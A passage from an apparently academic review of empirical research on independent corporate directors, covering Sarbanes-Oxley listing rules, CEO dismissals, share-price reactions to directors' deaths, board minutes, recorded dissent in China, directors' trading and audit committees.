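The method can inflate such figures. Companies that failed the audit committee rule were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to move to an independent majority. The method assumes those moves caused the whole difference in performance between the two groups, so it multiplies that difference by four. Suppose returns fell by 1 percentage point more in the first group only because Sarbanes-Oxley's other requirements cost those companies more. The resulting estimate would be that an independent majority lowers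 returns by 4 points. An ordinary regression doesn't multiply differences, though it can't deal with endogeneity. Its estimate of the gain in return on assets where information was easy to get was about a sixth of the figure in the table.

### Dismissals after the rules

Return on assets and q measure monitoring only indirectly. In *Board Structure and Monitoring*, Guo and Masulis (2015) instead used the rules to study dismissals. Of the 1,231 companies in their sample, 25% lacked an independent majority on the board at the end of 2001, and 69% lacked a fully independent nominating committee.

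Guo and Masulis read news reports to decide which departures were forced, instead of relying on age alone as Coles and colleagues did. They found 442 forced departures between 1996 and 2010, or about 2% of chief executives a year. They excluded chief executives who had broken the law or a company code of conduct. One was Mark Hurd, who left the computer maker Hewlett-Packard in 2010 after five years in which its shares had far outperformed the market. Firing someone for misconduct may be good monitoring, but it doesn't show how a board responds to poor results.

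For each rule, the researchers matched companies that failed it with similar companies in the same industry that already met it. They then calculated how much the chance of dismissal rose when performance dropped from good to poor. For share returns, this was a drop from beating the market by 23% to trailing it by 20%.

| Rule the company did not meet in 2001 | Measure of performance | Rise in the chance of dismissal before the rules | Extra rise after the rules, relative to companies that already complied |
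|---|---|---|---|
| Independent majority | Share return | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Independent majority | Change in operating profit | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Independent nominating committee | Share return | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Independent nominating committee | Change in operating profit | 0.65 points | 2.1 points |

At the companies that had to change, the link between poor results and dismissal more than doubled, relative to the trend at other companies. The operating profit figures compare each company with its industry, so industry-wide slumps alone do not explain the dismissals.

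The rules on audit and pay committees had no significant effect on dismissals. Companies that did not meet those rules went through the same scandals and faced the same new law, so something else about the period is less likely to explain the results.

An independent nominating committee mattered even at companies that already had an independent board majority, and it mattered more where the chief executive had sat on the committee. Some of the apparent effect of an independent majority may come from the committee, since 95% of the companies without an independent majority also lacked an independent nominating committee.

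This is some of the best evidence that formal independence improves monitoring. It can be reconciled with Coles and colleagues' test based on the same rules, which suggested that co-opted directors weaken the link between returns and dismissal, because the two studies make different comparisons. Guo and Masulis in effect compare the new independent directors with the employees and grey directors they replaced, while Coles and colleagues compare co-opted directors with those who predate the chief executive. A co-opted outsider could easily be a better monitor than the company's own finance director but a worse one than an outsider who doesn't owe the chief executive their seat.

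The companies that already complied are an imperfect benchmark because many of them changed their boards too. Dah, Frye and Hurst (2014), in *Board changes and CEO turnover*, found that about 26% of them reduced their number of independent directors after Sarbanes-Oxley, moving closer to the required 50%. CEO dismissals at these companies became less sensitive to performance, so part of the gap that Guo and Masulis measured could reflect weaker monitoring there. However, about 56% of compliant companies added independent directors, which should narrow the gap. Among the third of companies with the worst results, Guo and Masulis found that dismissals became significantly more common at those the rules had forced to adopt an independent majority, and did not change significantly at the others.

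Dah and Hurst (2016), in *Board composition, CEO turnover and firm value*, report the opposite, that boards dominated by independent directors were less likely to remove a chief executive for poor performance after Sarbanes-Oxley. One possible reason for the disagreement is that dismissals became rarer in general, perhaps because boards hesitated to change leaders during the financial crisis of 2007–2009. A before-and-after comparison would include that decline, whereas Guo and Masulis removed it by measuring the change against companies that already complied.

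### Whether companies became more open

Adams and Ferreira's model predicts that a chief executive who faces a tougher board may tell it less. In *When Do Independent Directors Improve Firms' Information Environments?* (2012), a draft of an article published in 2014, Armstrong, Core and Guay studied how openness changed at 1,892 companies after the new listing rules. About 30% of these companies had previously lacked a majority of independent directors.

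Researchers can't see what a chief executive tells the board, so Armstrong and colleagues measured what investors could learn. One measure used the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell shares. Dealers widen this gap when they suspect that some traders know more than they do. The part of the gap due to this suspicion generally shrank at companies that had to appoint more independent directors. Managers at these companies also published more frequent and more precise earnings forecasts. The new directors may have demanded better information, or managers may have offered it to attract good candidates.

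At companies where managers were well protected, however, forecasts became rarer and less precise as the board became more independent. Armstrong and colleagues judged protection by how many shares insiders held and by the proportion of independent directors who had joined under the current chief executive, which is close to co-option. The result fits Adams and Ferreira's prediction, although the other measures of openness showed no such pattern.

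The results also raise a doubt about Duchin and colleagues' study, which treated the difficulty of learning about a company as fixed. If independent directors can make a company more open, the losses at companies that are hard to learn about may shrink over time. Armstrong and colleagues' study gives some reason to expect this, because such companies showed no clear sign of improving less than others on six of its eight measures.

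However, public information is only a rough guide to what directors receive. A chief executive could publish careful forecasts for investors and still give directors a thick file an hour before the meeting.

### Friendly outsiders and loyal executives

Companies could meet the new rules by appointing outsiders whom the chief executive already knew. Wintoki and Xi (2019), in *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance*, examined how often this happened between 2000 and 2010. At companies that had to create an independent majority, the share of independent directors with social or professional ties to the chief executive rose by about 6 percentage points, and by 2010 these companies had twice as many such directors as before the rules. The share hardly changed at companies that already had an independent majority.

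The rise was strongest at small, young companies outside the S&P 1500 that few analysts covered. This may be why Fracassi and Tate, who studied only the S&P 1500, found that the share of independent directors with ties stayed roughly constant. Guo and Masulis's findings may also apply less well to small companies, because the average company in their sample that failed one of the rules was worth more than $6 billion. The rules could have tightened monitoring at large companies while bringing the chief executive's acquaintances onto the boards of small ones.

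Wintoki and Xi see the friendly appointments as a sensible response to a rule that didn't suit these companies. They found no fall in profitability at companies that made these appointments, and no association between the appointments and common signs of weak governance, such as takeover defenses. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate governance responses to director rule changes*, similarly conclude that companies' responses to the rules look more like an attempt to find the best mix of controls than an attempt to protect managers.

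Companies in areas with few potential directors did not add more friendly directors than other companies did, which suggests that a shortage of candidates was not the main reason companies turned to people they knew. For appointments between 2004 and 2008, Wintoki and Xi could often see who had proposed the new director. Chief executives were more likely than search firms or large shareholders to have proposed a friendly one.

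That finding fits evasion at least as well as a search for efficiency. Profits did not fall, but this is weak evidence against evasion, because even a large change in monitoring may barely affect profits. Wintoki and Xi also assume in their own explanation that friendly directors monitor less, and that companies chose them partly for this reason. So even if shareholders lost no money, these companies raised their independence ratios without getting all the monitoring the rules were meant to bring.

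A chief executive can also respond by changing the management team. Kim and Lu (2015), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, measured what share of the four highest-ranking executives below the chief executive were that person's appointees. This share rose more at companies that had to create an independent majority than at companies that already had one. The new appointees were more likely to have worked or studied with the chief executive, or to have belonged to the same organization. Most executives who lost a place in the top four stayed with the company, but the chief executive's appointees moved above them.

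Such appointments can weaken monitoring, because executives who owe their jobs to the chief executive are less likely to tell independent directors what the chief executive wants to hide. They could also reduce the benefits that Hoitash and Mkrtchyan found when directors had ties to other executives.

Kim and Lu found the increase only at companies where ties between the chief executive and independent directors had not grown. Chief executives therefore seem to treat friendly directors and loyal executives as substitutes. Kim and Lu also examined companies with a controlling shareholder, which had to obey Sarbanes-Oxley but not the majority rule, and concluded that the act did not explain their findings.

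Kim and Lu found that closer ties within management went with better performance at companies that outsiders found hard to learn about, perhaps because a close team could decide faster and share information more freely. They found no such benefit at companies where information was easy to get. Duchin and colleagues found independent directors most useful at companies of this second kind, so the chief executive may have built a loyal team there mainly to keep control.

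### Directors who became independent on paper

Some companies met the requirement without changing any directors. Suppose two nine-member boards each have four independent directors and a former executive. At one company, the executive left four years ago, so he can count as independent under the new rules and give the board its majority. At the other, the executive left last year, so the company has to bring in a new independent director.

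Donald Bowen wrote in *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that relabeling directors made boards more independent "legally, but not economically". The directors' relationships with the chief executive were largely unchanged. Comparing companies that brought in new directors with companies that relabeled existing ones therefore separates the effect of new people from the effect of a new label.

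*Revisiting board independence mandates* (Bowen and Taillard, 2025) makes this comparison. In their summary for the *Review of Finance*, Bowen and Taillard report that return on assets fell by 2.7 percentage points at companies that had to replace directors, relative to those that could relabel them. The companies that replaced directors had higher overheads and lower output per worker. Their boards lost former employees who knew the business, and the new directors were more likely to join monitoring committees.

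Bowen and Taillard conclude that most boards had struck a reasonable balance between advice and monitoring before the new listing rules. But they measured performance, so their results don't contradict Guo and Masulis's finding that monitoring increased. A new board may dismiss a failing chief executive sooner and still give worse advice about running the business.

Bowen's earlier work is similarly ambiguous. The share of investment that went to research and acquisitions was 28.3% higher at companies that relabeled directors than at companies that appointed new ones. The new directors may have blocked wasteful acquisitions, or they may have turned down good research because they didn't understand it.

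Companies weren't assigned to the two groups fully at random either. A company with a long-retired employee on its board may differ from one whose non-independent directors are current executives or the founder's relatives. Bowen and Taillard reply that directors' work histories mostly predate the rules, and that the two groups' performance moved in parallel until 2002. They also reject the explanations that performance fell because the replacements were co-opted or because any change of directors is disruptive.

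### What share prices show when a director dies

Rules affect thousands of companies at once, so other events of the same period can distort the results. Sudden deaths occur at different companies on different dates, and for reasons unrelated to the business. Researchers study them with an event study, which, as in the research on acquisitions, compares a share price's movement with the market's:

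abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market's movement

Suppose a company's shares normally move in line with the market. Around the day a director dies, the market rises by 1.0% and the company's shares rise by 0.2%. The abnormal return is −0.8%, a loss of $32 million for a company worth $4 billion. Other news could easily have moved one company's shares this much, so researchers average the abnormal returns over many deaths.

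Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, applied this method to American companies between 1994 and 2007. An earlier draft, *The Value of Independent Directors* (Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen, 2008), describes how they selected the cases. They searched thousands of newspaper articles and company filings for directors who had died. They included deaths from heart attacks, strokes and accidents, along with other deaths that reports described as unexpected. They excluded suicides and deaths from illnesses such as cancer, which investors might have expected.

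According to a summary by HKUST, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the final sample contained 229 sudden deaths, 108 of them of independent directors. When an independent director died, the share price fell by 0.85% on average, or about $35 million for a company of average size in the sample. The size of the fall also depended on the director:

- If the current chief executive had appointed the director, the abnormal return was 1.8 percentage points higher.
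- Each extra year that the director had served made it 0.16 points higher.
- The fall was larger if the director chaired the board, sat on the audit committee or held the swing vote between insiders and outsiders.

The 1.8-point difference is about twice the average fall. If 47% of the independent directors who died were co-opted, the average proportion in Coles and colleagues' sample, the share price would have fallen by about 1.7% when a non-co-opted director died and risen by about 0.1% when a co-opted one did. This rough calculation suggests that investors saw little value in formally independent directors whom the current chief executive had appointed. Long service can't explain the difference, because co-opted directors have usually served for less time and the share price fell more when a director with short service died.

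The price reaction also depends on the expected successor, because it measures the gap between the director who died and the likely replacement. A very good director's death might not move the price at all if investors expect an equally good successor. Any replacement will be co-opted, meaning appointed after the chief executive took office, so the board permanently loses a non-co-opted member when a director who predates the chief executive dies, but not when a co-opted director does.

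With only 108 deaths, chance could have a large effect on these results. Suppose the standard deviation of companies' abnormal returns around any date is 4 percentage points. The average over 108 deaths would then have a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a fall of 0.85% would be only just distinguishable from zero. The difference between two groups of 54 would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the 1.8-point difference would also be only just distinguishable from zero.

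A larger study gives a less clear result. Kirsten Tangaa Nielsen and one of the original authors extended the work to other countries in *Essays on the Value of CEOs and Directors* (Tangaa Nielsen, 2021). They studied 806 board seats left empty by sudden deaths between 2000 and 2019, of which 554 belonged to independent directors. The average abnormal return was a statistically insignificant −0.10% for independent directors and a significant −1.22% for inside directors.

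That comparison is unfair to independent directors, because when an inside director dies, the company usually loses an executive as well. To control for ability, Tangaa Nielsen studied directors who were independent at one company and insiders or grey directors at another. When one of these directors died, the share price did about 2.7 to 2.8 percentage points worse at the company where the director was independent.

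This is better evidence for the value of independence itself, because the same person held both seats. But it rests on few cases. The 806 seats belonged to 638 people, so at most 168 people held more than one seat, and the comparison can use only those who had different roles at different companies.

In the worldwide results, the price reaction to a director's death was 0.82 points higher where a law or governance code called for independent directors than where companies had appointed them voluntarily. Directors appointed to satisfy a requirement, such as a listing rule, may therefore be worth less to shareholders, though countries with such requirements may differ in other ways.

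### Lost monitoring, advice or contacts

A fall in the share price suggests that investors expected to lose something of value, but it doesn't show what. Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen acknowledge in their draft that they did not separate a director's role as a monitor from their role as an adviser.

Two of the detailed results favor monitoring over advice as the explanation. Share prices fell more after the deaths of audit committee members, whose main task is to check the accounts. They fell less after the deaths of directors whom the current chief executive had appointed, even though a chief executive should be more willing to take their advice. But neither result settles the matter, since a financial expert on the audit committee may also give good advice on borrowing or acquisitions.

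Directors also bring contacts. Another paper in Tangaa Nielsen's dissertation studied the sudden deaths of 42 executives and directors of S&P 500 companies. Share prices fell by 0.11% on average across about 7,000 other companies whose executives or directors had ties to the person who died. Most of these companies had presumably not lost a monitor of their own, so investors seem to value useful contacts separately from monitoring.

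This matters for Fogel, Ma and Morck (2014), in *Powerful Independent Directors*, who argue that well-connected directors are better monitors. They mapped a network of about 300,000 executives and directors from 1998 to 2009, and linked two people if they had ever served at the same company in the same year. They then ranked everyone on four measures:

- how many direct contacts the person has
- how few steps separate the person from everyone else
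- how often the person lies on the shortest route between two others
- how well connected the person's own contacts are

Fogel and colleagues called a director powerful if he or she ranked in the top fifth on at least three of these four measures. Ray Wilkins Jr., a director of the tax preparation company H&R Block, narrowly missed this standard in 2000. He ranked in the top fifth on the second and fourth measures because he knew some very well-connected people, but he had too few direct contacts to rank that high on the other two.

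They found no link between formal independence and Tobin's q, but q was about 4% higher at companies where independent directors held a majority and most of them were powerful. Independent directors held a majority in 91% of the yearly observations, and most of them were powerful in only 52%. Companies with powerful independent boards also removed more chief executives after poor performance and made fewer acquisitions that harmed shareholders.

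Successful companies may attract well-connected directors, so Fogel and colleagues also looked at sudden deaths. Share prices fell by a statistically significant amount when a powerful independent director died, but not when other independent directors died. Fogel and colleagues suggest that powerful directors accounted for much of the fall that Nguyen and Nielsen found. Prices may still have fallen after the other deaths, because a real fall can fail to reach significance, especially when there are few deaths to study.

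In their view, powerful directors have their own sources of information and enough standing to challenge a chief executive. The finding on dismissals supports this, because contacts alone would not make a board more willing to dismiss someone. The deaths are weaker evidence, because a company that loses a powerful director also loses the director's contacts.

In Fracassi and Tate's study of deaths and retirements, companies became more valuable after a director with ties to the chief executive left. This seems to conflict with the result above, but the two studies measure different connections. A director who knows executives at 20 other companies has independent ways to check what management tells the board, while a director who is friends with the chief executive has a reason not to check. Directors often have both kinds of connection, because someone who knows many executives is more likely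 to know the chief executive too.

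## Board minutes, votes and laboratory experiments

Researchers who study new rules and sudden deaths have to guess from dismissals and share prices what happened in the boardroom. A few researchers have observed directors more closely by reading confidential minutes, collecting individual votes, examining directors' share trades or asking people to make decisions in experiments.

### Minutes from eleven Israeli companies

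Boards rarely let outsiders read their minutes, but the Israeli authority that oversees state-owned companies let Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read those of eleven companies for *What do boards really do?* (2013). According to their 2011 working paper, the state owned all of nine companies and about half of the other two. The minutes covered one year at each company between 2007 and 2009, ran to 4,758 pages and recorded what each person said at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings.

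Schwartz-Ziv divided the minutes into 2,459 items (1,422 decisions and 1,037 updates from management). She classed each topic as supervisory (such as audits, contracts and financial reports) or managerial (such as budgets, projects and strategy), then noted what the board did about it.

| What the board did | Average company | Range across companies |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed a supervisory topic | 67% of items | 45% to 88% |
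| Asked for more information or a later update | 8.0% of items | 1% to 21% |
| Made a small change to a proposal | 4.7% of items | 0% to 11% |
| Helped to work out what the company should do | 3.4% of items | 0% to 8% |
| Had at least two options to choose from | 1.0% of decisions | 0% to 5% |
| Went against the chief executive, fully or partly | 2.5% of decisions | 0% to 8% |
| Did not vote unanimously | 3.3% of decisions | 0% to 19% |

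The 67% is a rough figure, because only one person coded the items and some of the categories are debatable. The supervisory items include 361 formalities, such as approving the minutes of the previous meeting, but not the hiring and firing of executives. These two choices largely cancel out. Of all items, 69% were coded as supervisory. Removing the formalities lowers the share to 64%, and counting the hiring and firing of executives as supervision then raises it to 67%.

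However, an item counts as supervisory even if the directors listened in silence, so their actions are better evidence of monitoring. They asked for information, took an initiative or went against the chief executive on 19% of items, and did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings. The second figure is higher mostly because each meeting covered several items. A typical meeting covered six, so a board that acted on a random 19% of items would do so at least once in 1 − 0.81⁶ ≈ 72% of meetings.

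The boards were most active on matters central to monitoring. They took an initiative on 37% of the items about appointing or dismissing an executive, and asked for more information on 26% of audit items. They went against the chief executive in only 1% of decisions on business matters. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new one and told the board afterwards. The board's only decision was to approve the legal papers two meetings later.

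Directors were also much more active in committees. The odds of their asking for more information were about 3.5 times as high in a committee meeting as in a full board meeting, and the odds of their opposing the chief executive were more than four times as high. Committees may see proposals earlier, when they are easier to change.

Directors did less when outsiders made up a larger share of those present, a less welcome result for supporters of independent boards. When the share of outside directors at a meeting was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of a request for information were about 14% lower and the odds of going against the chief executive about 11% lower. The law bars the chief executive from these boards, so this isn't a comparison between outsiders and executives. The other directors were probably mostly civil servants and employee representatives, who may have known more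 about the company. The sample had only eleven companies, so one or two passive boards with many outsiders could also explain the result.

The minutes also record dismissals that outsiders would have missed. Four of the eleven companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive that year, and in at least two cases a departure that looked voluntary was not. One chief executive, who was good at launching projects but poor at daily management, stopped reporting the operating figures to the board as they got worse. The directors agreed that the company needed someone else and made this clear to the chief executive, who found a job elsewhere. The company publicly thanked the chief executive for a significant contribution. Guo and Masulis, who relied on news reports, would probably have counted this as a voluntary departure. If independent boards are especially good at arranging quiet exits,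 studies of dismissals understate how much these boards monitor.

These boards differ from those of American listed companies. Government ministers appointed the directors, who received between $185 and $350 per meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on their performance or the company's. A chief executive with no formal say over nominations should find it harder to build a loyal board, yet votes against management were still rare. A chief executive's control over nominations therefore can't fully explain unanimous votes.

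### What a unanimous vote can mean

Directors may all vote for a proposal because they agree with it, are deferring to the chief executive or have already negotiated changes in private, and the result of the vote doesn't show which reason applied.

Minutes can sometimes separate these explanations. At two of the Israeli companies, the board thought the chief executive's proposed budget was far too high. One board demanded large cuts and a new budget. At the other company, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the budget. Judging by votes alone, the second board would seem to have been satisfied. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also found many cases in which directors still disagreed at the end of a discussion, but the minority voted with the majority.

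Boards can approve similar proposals after very different amounts of monitoring. The chief executives of two large companies wanted their boards to approve costly early retirement plans. One board approved its plan after the chief executive gave a total cost without explaining what it included. The other received a detailed breakdown of the costs, then asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire in their place. It approved the plan only at the next meeting, after discussing the answers.

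Even full minutes don't cover telephone calls and private meetings. Suppose the managers at each of three companies have 100 proposals in mind, ten of which would harm shareholders.

| How the board works | Harmful proposals dropped before the meeting | Harmful proposals blocked by a vote | Harmful proposals approved | Recorded votes against management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors defer to management | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 of 100 |
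| Management consults directors privately | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 of 92 |
| Directors object openly | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 of 100 |

The first two boards have identical voting records, but one approves five times as many harmful proposals as the other. The board that objects openly dissents the most, and the number of harmful proposals it approves falls between theirs. A low rate of dissent, such as the near-unanimity of Enron's board, is therefore weak evidence of either good or bad monitoring.

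### Recorded votes in China

Since 2004, China's securities regulator has required listed companies to disclose how independent directors vote and the reasons they give for dissenting. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, used these records to study every listed company from 2004 to 2012. They counted abstentions as dissent, because a proposal passes only if a majority votes yes.

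They found dissent on 859 proposals at 609 meetings, or about 0.6% of all board meetings. Over the nine years, 5.9% of independent directors dissented at least once, usually alone. About 30% of the disputed proposals concerned investments, acquisitions or restructuring, and another 16% were deals with related parties, such as a company that the controlling shareholder also owns. A controlling shareholder can use such deals to take money from the other shareholders. Dissent was more common at companies that made more of these deals and at companies with poor results, as one would expect if directors were reacting to real problems.

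A dissenting vote rarely stopped anything. The typical board had nine members, only three of them independent, and 92% of the disputed proposals passed.

To find out which directors dissent, Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted differently on the same proposal, so differences between companies or their management can't explain why only some objected. The comparison covered 721 proposals, and the average director in it had a 34% chance of dissenting.

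- Directors in their first term were about 5 percentage points less likely to dissent than those in their second. Chinese directors can serve only two terms, so a director in the second has no reappointment to lose.
- A director who was ten years older was about 3 points less likely to dissent, perhaps because younger directors have more to gain from a good reputation.
- Directors with more press coverage or more seats on other boards were more likely to dissent.
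- Chief executives and chairs of other companies were the least likely to dissent. Lawyers were the most likely.
- Directors with a social tie to the company's leaders, such as a shared employer or home province, were less likely to dissent.

The difference between first and second terms is some of the most direct evidence that formally independent directors hold back because they want to keep their seats. Experience did not seem to explain the gap, which remained after the researchers accounted for time spent as a director in the same industry. The result for social ties agrees with most research on American boards, but it comes from individual votes instead of pay or share prices.

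The comparison leaves out every board on which nobody objected. When the researchers added similar companies without dissent, first-term directors no longer seemed less willing to object. The researchers suggest that managers avoid making bad proposals when they know the directors are ready to oppose them. If so, some of the most effective monitoring in China does not appear in the voting records.

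Dissent may have effects even when the proposal passes. The share price fell by 2.0% to 2.6% on average in the weeks around the announcement. Banks lent less to these companies afterwards, and the regulator almost always opened an investigation. Much of this depends on the disclosure rule. American companies don't have to publish their directors' votes, so a lone objector there would not alert investors in the same way.

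Dissent has mixed effects on a director's career. Over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues on the same board. But 10.7% of dissenters left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of other directors, and companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters, compared with 55.6% of the others. For a director in a first term, the higher chance of leaving early (0.036) and the lower chance of reappointment (0.11) could add up to a loss of about 0.15 seats, which would cancel out the gain.

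Du, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a different Chinese record, the formal opinions that independent directors publish on major decisions. Investors seemed to value directors who criticized a decision, but these directors tended to lose more board seats. The researchers suggest that many companies prefer lax monitors. The findings only partly support Fama and Jensen's argument that directors build a reputation for vigilance, since investors may value a vigilant director but be unable to offer one a seat.

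Fear of punishment may be a stronger motive. At companies that the authorities punished for wrongdoing, about 44% of the independent directors also received a penalty. Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissent reduced this risk to about 31%, though the result was significant only at the 10% level. A dissenter's fellow directors seemed to benefit almost as much, which gives each director a reason to hope that someone else will object.

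*Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, a newer study in *Management Science*, supports this explanation. Chinese independent directors became more likely to vote against management after they saw the regulator penalize another director in their network for negligence. The effect was long-lasting. In the working paper version, by Ding and co-authors, the effect was also stronger when the two directors had the same profession or gender, and at companies at higher risk of a penalty. The directors' formal independence did not change after the penalty, so something else changed how they voted.

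### What directors' share trades suggest about their knowledge

Directors who want to object still need to know what is going on. Ravina and Sapienza (2010), in *What Do Independent Directors Know?*, estimated how much independent directors know from the profits they made trading their own company's shares. One profitable trade may be luck, but independent directors as a group should not keep beating the market unless they know something other investors don't.

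The researchers studied about 528,000 trades at 10,654 American companies between 1986 and 2003, including 196,211 by independent directors. They compared these directors with executives at the same company, who should know as much about it as anyone. Independent directors beat the market when they bought shares, and over most periods they did only slightly worse than the executives. Members of the audit committee earned up to 1.89 percentage points more than other independent directors, which suggests that committee work gives them useful information.

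Sales are harder to interpret because people also sell shares to raise cash or spread their risks. On average, neither group beat the market when selling, but both did when they sold before a large fall in the share price or around a restatement of the accounts. Some independent directors therefore seem to have known about trouble before investors did. Their trades don't show whether they tried to do anything about it.

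The gap between executives' and independent directors' trading returns was widest at companies with the weakest governance, where executives beat the market by 21%. Independent directors therefore seem to be at the greatest disadvantage where shareholders most need them. The gap disappeared at the best-governed companies, which Ravina and Sapienza take as a sign that directors there are better informed. But executives at those companies did not beat the market either, so the lack of a gap could also mean that neither group was trading on inside information.

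Trading profits are also evidence of only some kinds of knowledge. A director who expects a successful product launch can profit from buying shares while knowing nothing about a dubious accounting scheme that executives are hiding. Only about half of a company's independent directors traded in a typical year, and the better-informed ones may have been more willing to trade.

### Uninformed outsiders in the laboratory

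In *Corporate board composition, protocols, and voting behavior*, Gillette, Noe and Rebello (2003) studied the extreme case in which outside directors know only what insiders tell them. In the experiment as they first reported it, finance and MBA students formed boards of three insiders and four outsiders. In each round, a monitor drew a chip that made a project good or bad with equal probability, and only the insiders saw the result. After a discussion, everyone voted in secret. Insiders could vote yes or no, while outsiders could vote no or abstain.

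Insiders earned at least $0.90 if the board approved the project, good or bad, and at most $0.60 if it did not. Outsiders earned $0.70 from a good project, nothing from a bad one and about $0.50 if the board rejected the project. Projects were equally likely to be good or bad, so outsiders who approved every project could expect 0.5 × $0.70 = $0.35 a round, less than the $0.50 they would get by rejecting every project. If the insiders were honest, outsiders could approve only the good projects and expect 0.5 × $0.70 + 0.5 × $0.50 = $0.60. Insiders also earned more by being honest than by having every project rejected, but they could earn still more by persuading the outsiders that a bad project was good.

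| Board | Good projects approved | Bad projects rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Seven insiders | 17 of 18 | 0 of 12 |
| Three insiders and four outsiders, new groups each round | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Three insiders and four outsiders, same group throughout | 13 of 18 | 30 of 32 |
| Same group throughout, no discussion | 9 of 16 | 10 of 14 |

Boards made up only of insiders approved every bad project, while boards with a majority of outsiders rejected almost all of them, even though the outsiders had no information of their own. In some sessions, insiders who failed to vote together risked a fine. The researchers' model had suggested that this would help keep insiders honest, but it made little difference.

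Mistakes were more common when the same people stayed together, as they do on a real board. In four of the five sessions with fixed groups, insiders tried to pass off the first bad project as a good one. Some outsiders later became so suspicious that they blocked good projects. Independent directors who can't check what management tells them may therefore reject most bad projects but also some good ones.

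These results are encouraging about uninformed directors, but the outsiders in the experiment were trustworthy by design because they gained nothing by pleasing the insiders and had no board seats to lose. They could also work out from their earnings after each round whether the insiders had lied, whereas a real board may need years to discover that an acquisition was a mistake.

An outside majority may not always be necessary. Gillette, Noe and Rebello's *Board structures around the world* reports a follow-up experiment in which even insider-controlled boards often chose the best policy for the institution. Two-tiered boards did so more often.

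### A friend's bonus

Another experiment kept the information the same and varied the directors' relationship with the chief executive. Rose, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties Between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?*, recruited 56 experienced directors of American companies. Each imagined sitting on the board of a fictitious company and decided how much to cut from its research and development budget. A cut of at least $10 million would raise that year's profits enough to earn the chief executive a bonus, but it might hurt the company later. Some participants imagined that the chief executive was a friend, and some of these also imagined that the company had disclosed the friendship.

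Accounting Today's *Disclosure of CEO-Director Ties Not Always Beneficial* reports that 6% of the directors without a friendship were willing to cut enough to trigger the bonus, compared with 28% of those with an undisclosed friendship and 62% of those with a disclosed one. The Conference Board's *There Are Risks in Having the CEO's Pals on the Board* (2014) reports that directors with a disclosed friendship were willing to cut 66% more than those with an undisclosed one.

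The percentages fit small groups of 17, 18 and 21 directors, of whom 1, 5 and 13 respectively made the large cut. The difference between one and five could easily be chance, so on this measure the experiment doesn't establish that an undisclosed friendship matters. The difference between one and 13 is much too large to be chance. The difference between five and 13, which reflects the effect of disclosure itself, is borderline, though the average cut was also larger with disclosure.

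The researchers argue that disclosure gave directors a moral license: having been open about the friendship, they felt freer to favor their friend. Alternatively, imagining a public disclosure may have made the friendship more prominent in their minds. That second explanation would give less reason to expect the same effect in real companies, where directors are already well aware of their friendships.

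In a second experiment, Rose and colleagues asked MBA students to act as shareholders. The students were more likely to agree with the cuts when they knew about the friendship, although disclosure is supposed to help shareholders judge such decisions for themselves. Disclosure therefore made shareholders less critical, as well as making directors more generous to the chief executive.

A friend whom participants only imagine may have less influence than a real one, who can ask for support in person and may return the favor. The participants also decided alone and did not risk losing a board seat. But a real director has colleagues who might object, lawyers to consult and a reputation to lose if the cut turns out badly. The students who refused to approve a version of Enron's Fastow proposal show that people can be stricter in an exercise than directors are in a boardroom. The direction of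 the effects in Rose and colleagues' experiment is therefore more informative than the percentages.

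## Evidence on misconduct, accidents and specialised committees

Most research on boards is about what directors do for shareholders. A safety committee, however, is supposed to protect people who mostly own no shares in the company, and protecting them can cost shareholders money. The closest evidence for such a committee comes from committees with a narrow checking job and from companies that harmed outsiders.

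### Audit committees

An audit committee resembles a safety committee in that it usually has only three or four members and has to find problems that managers may prefer to hide. Sarbanes-Oxley also requires every member to be formally independent, so studies that compare audit committees compare directors who all pass a bright-line test.

Cassell, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-opted Audit Committees*, related the share of each audit committee that was co-opted to misstatements in the accounts and to discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates. Suppose customers owe a company $100 million, and similar companies expect to lose 5% of such debts. If the managers assume they will lose only 2%, the extra $3 million in reported profit is a discretionary accrual.

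Companies whose audit committees were more co-opted had more misstatements and larger discretionary accruals. The true difference in misstatements may be greater, because a lax committee finds fewer of them. But the chief executive's tenure may explain part of the link, as it may for dismissals.

In *The audit committee*, Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014) studied friendship instead of appointment dates at American listed companies from 2004 to 2008. The sample contained about 2,000 companies, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Study Says Many CEOs are Too Friendly with Audit Committees* (2014). At almost 40% of them, the chief executive had social ties to the audit committee, on average to nearly half its members.

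When the chief executive and committee members had friendship ties through the same club or charity, such as the Augusta National Golf Club, companies had larger discretionary accruals and spent less on their outside audit. Their auditors were also less likely to warn that the company might not survive, or to report weaknesses in its internal controls. Ties from having worked or studied at the same place made no significant difference.

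Together, these signs suggest lenient oversight. Fewer warnings and a cheaper audit could mean that the company is healthy, but a healthy company has less reason to manipulate its profits.

The result is hard to reconcile with Fracassi and Tate's finding that former colleagues of the chief executive accounted for most of the harm. A former colleague may be too lenient about acquisitions but still know where to look for trouble in the accounts. Neither study justifies treating one kind of tie as harmless in general.

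Chief executives may also influence the committee's expertise. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (2023) reports that companies with powerful chief executives were less likely to appoint accounting experts to their audit committees. They were especially unlikely to appoint experienced, high-status experts with no social ties to the chief executive, or to let them chair the committee. Where these experts were missing, powerful chief executives tended to use their discretion over the accounts to meet or just beat analysts' profit forecasts.

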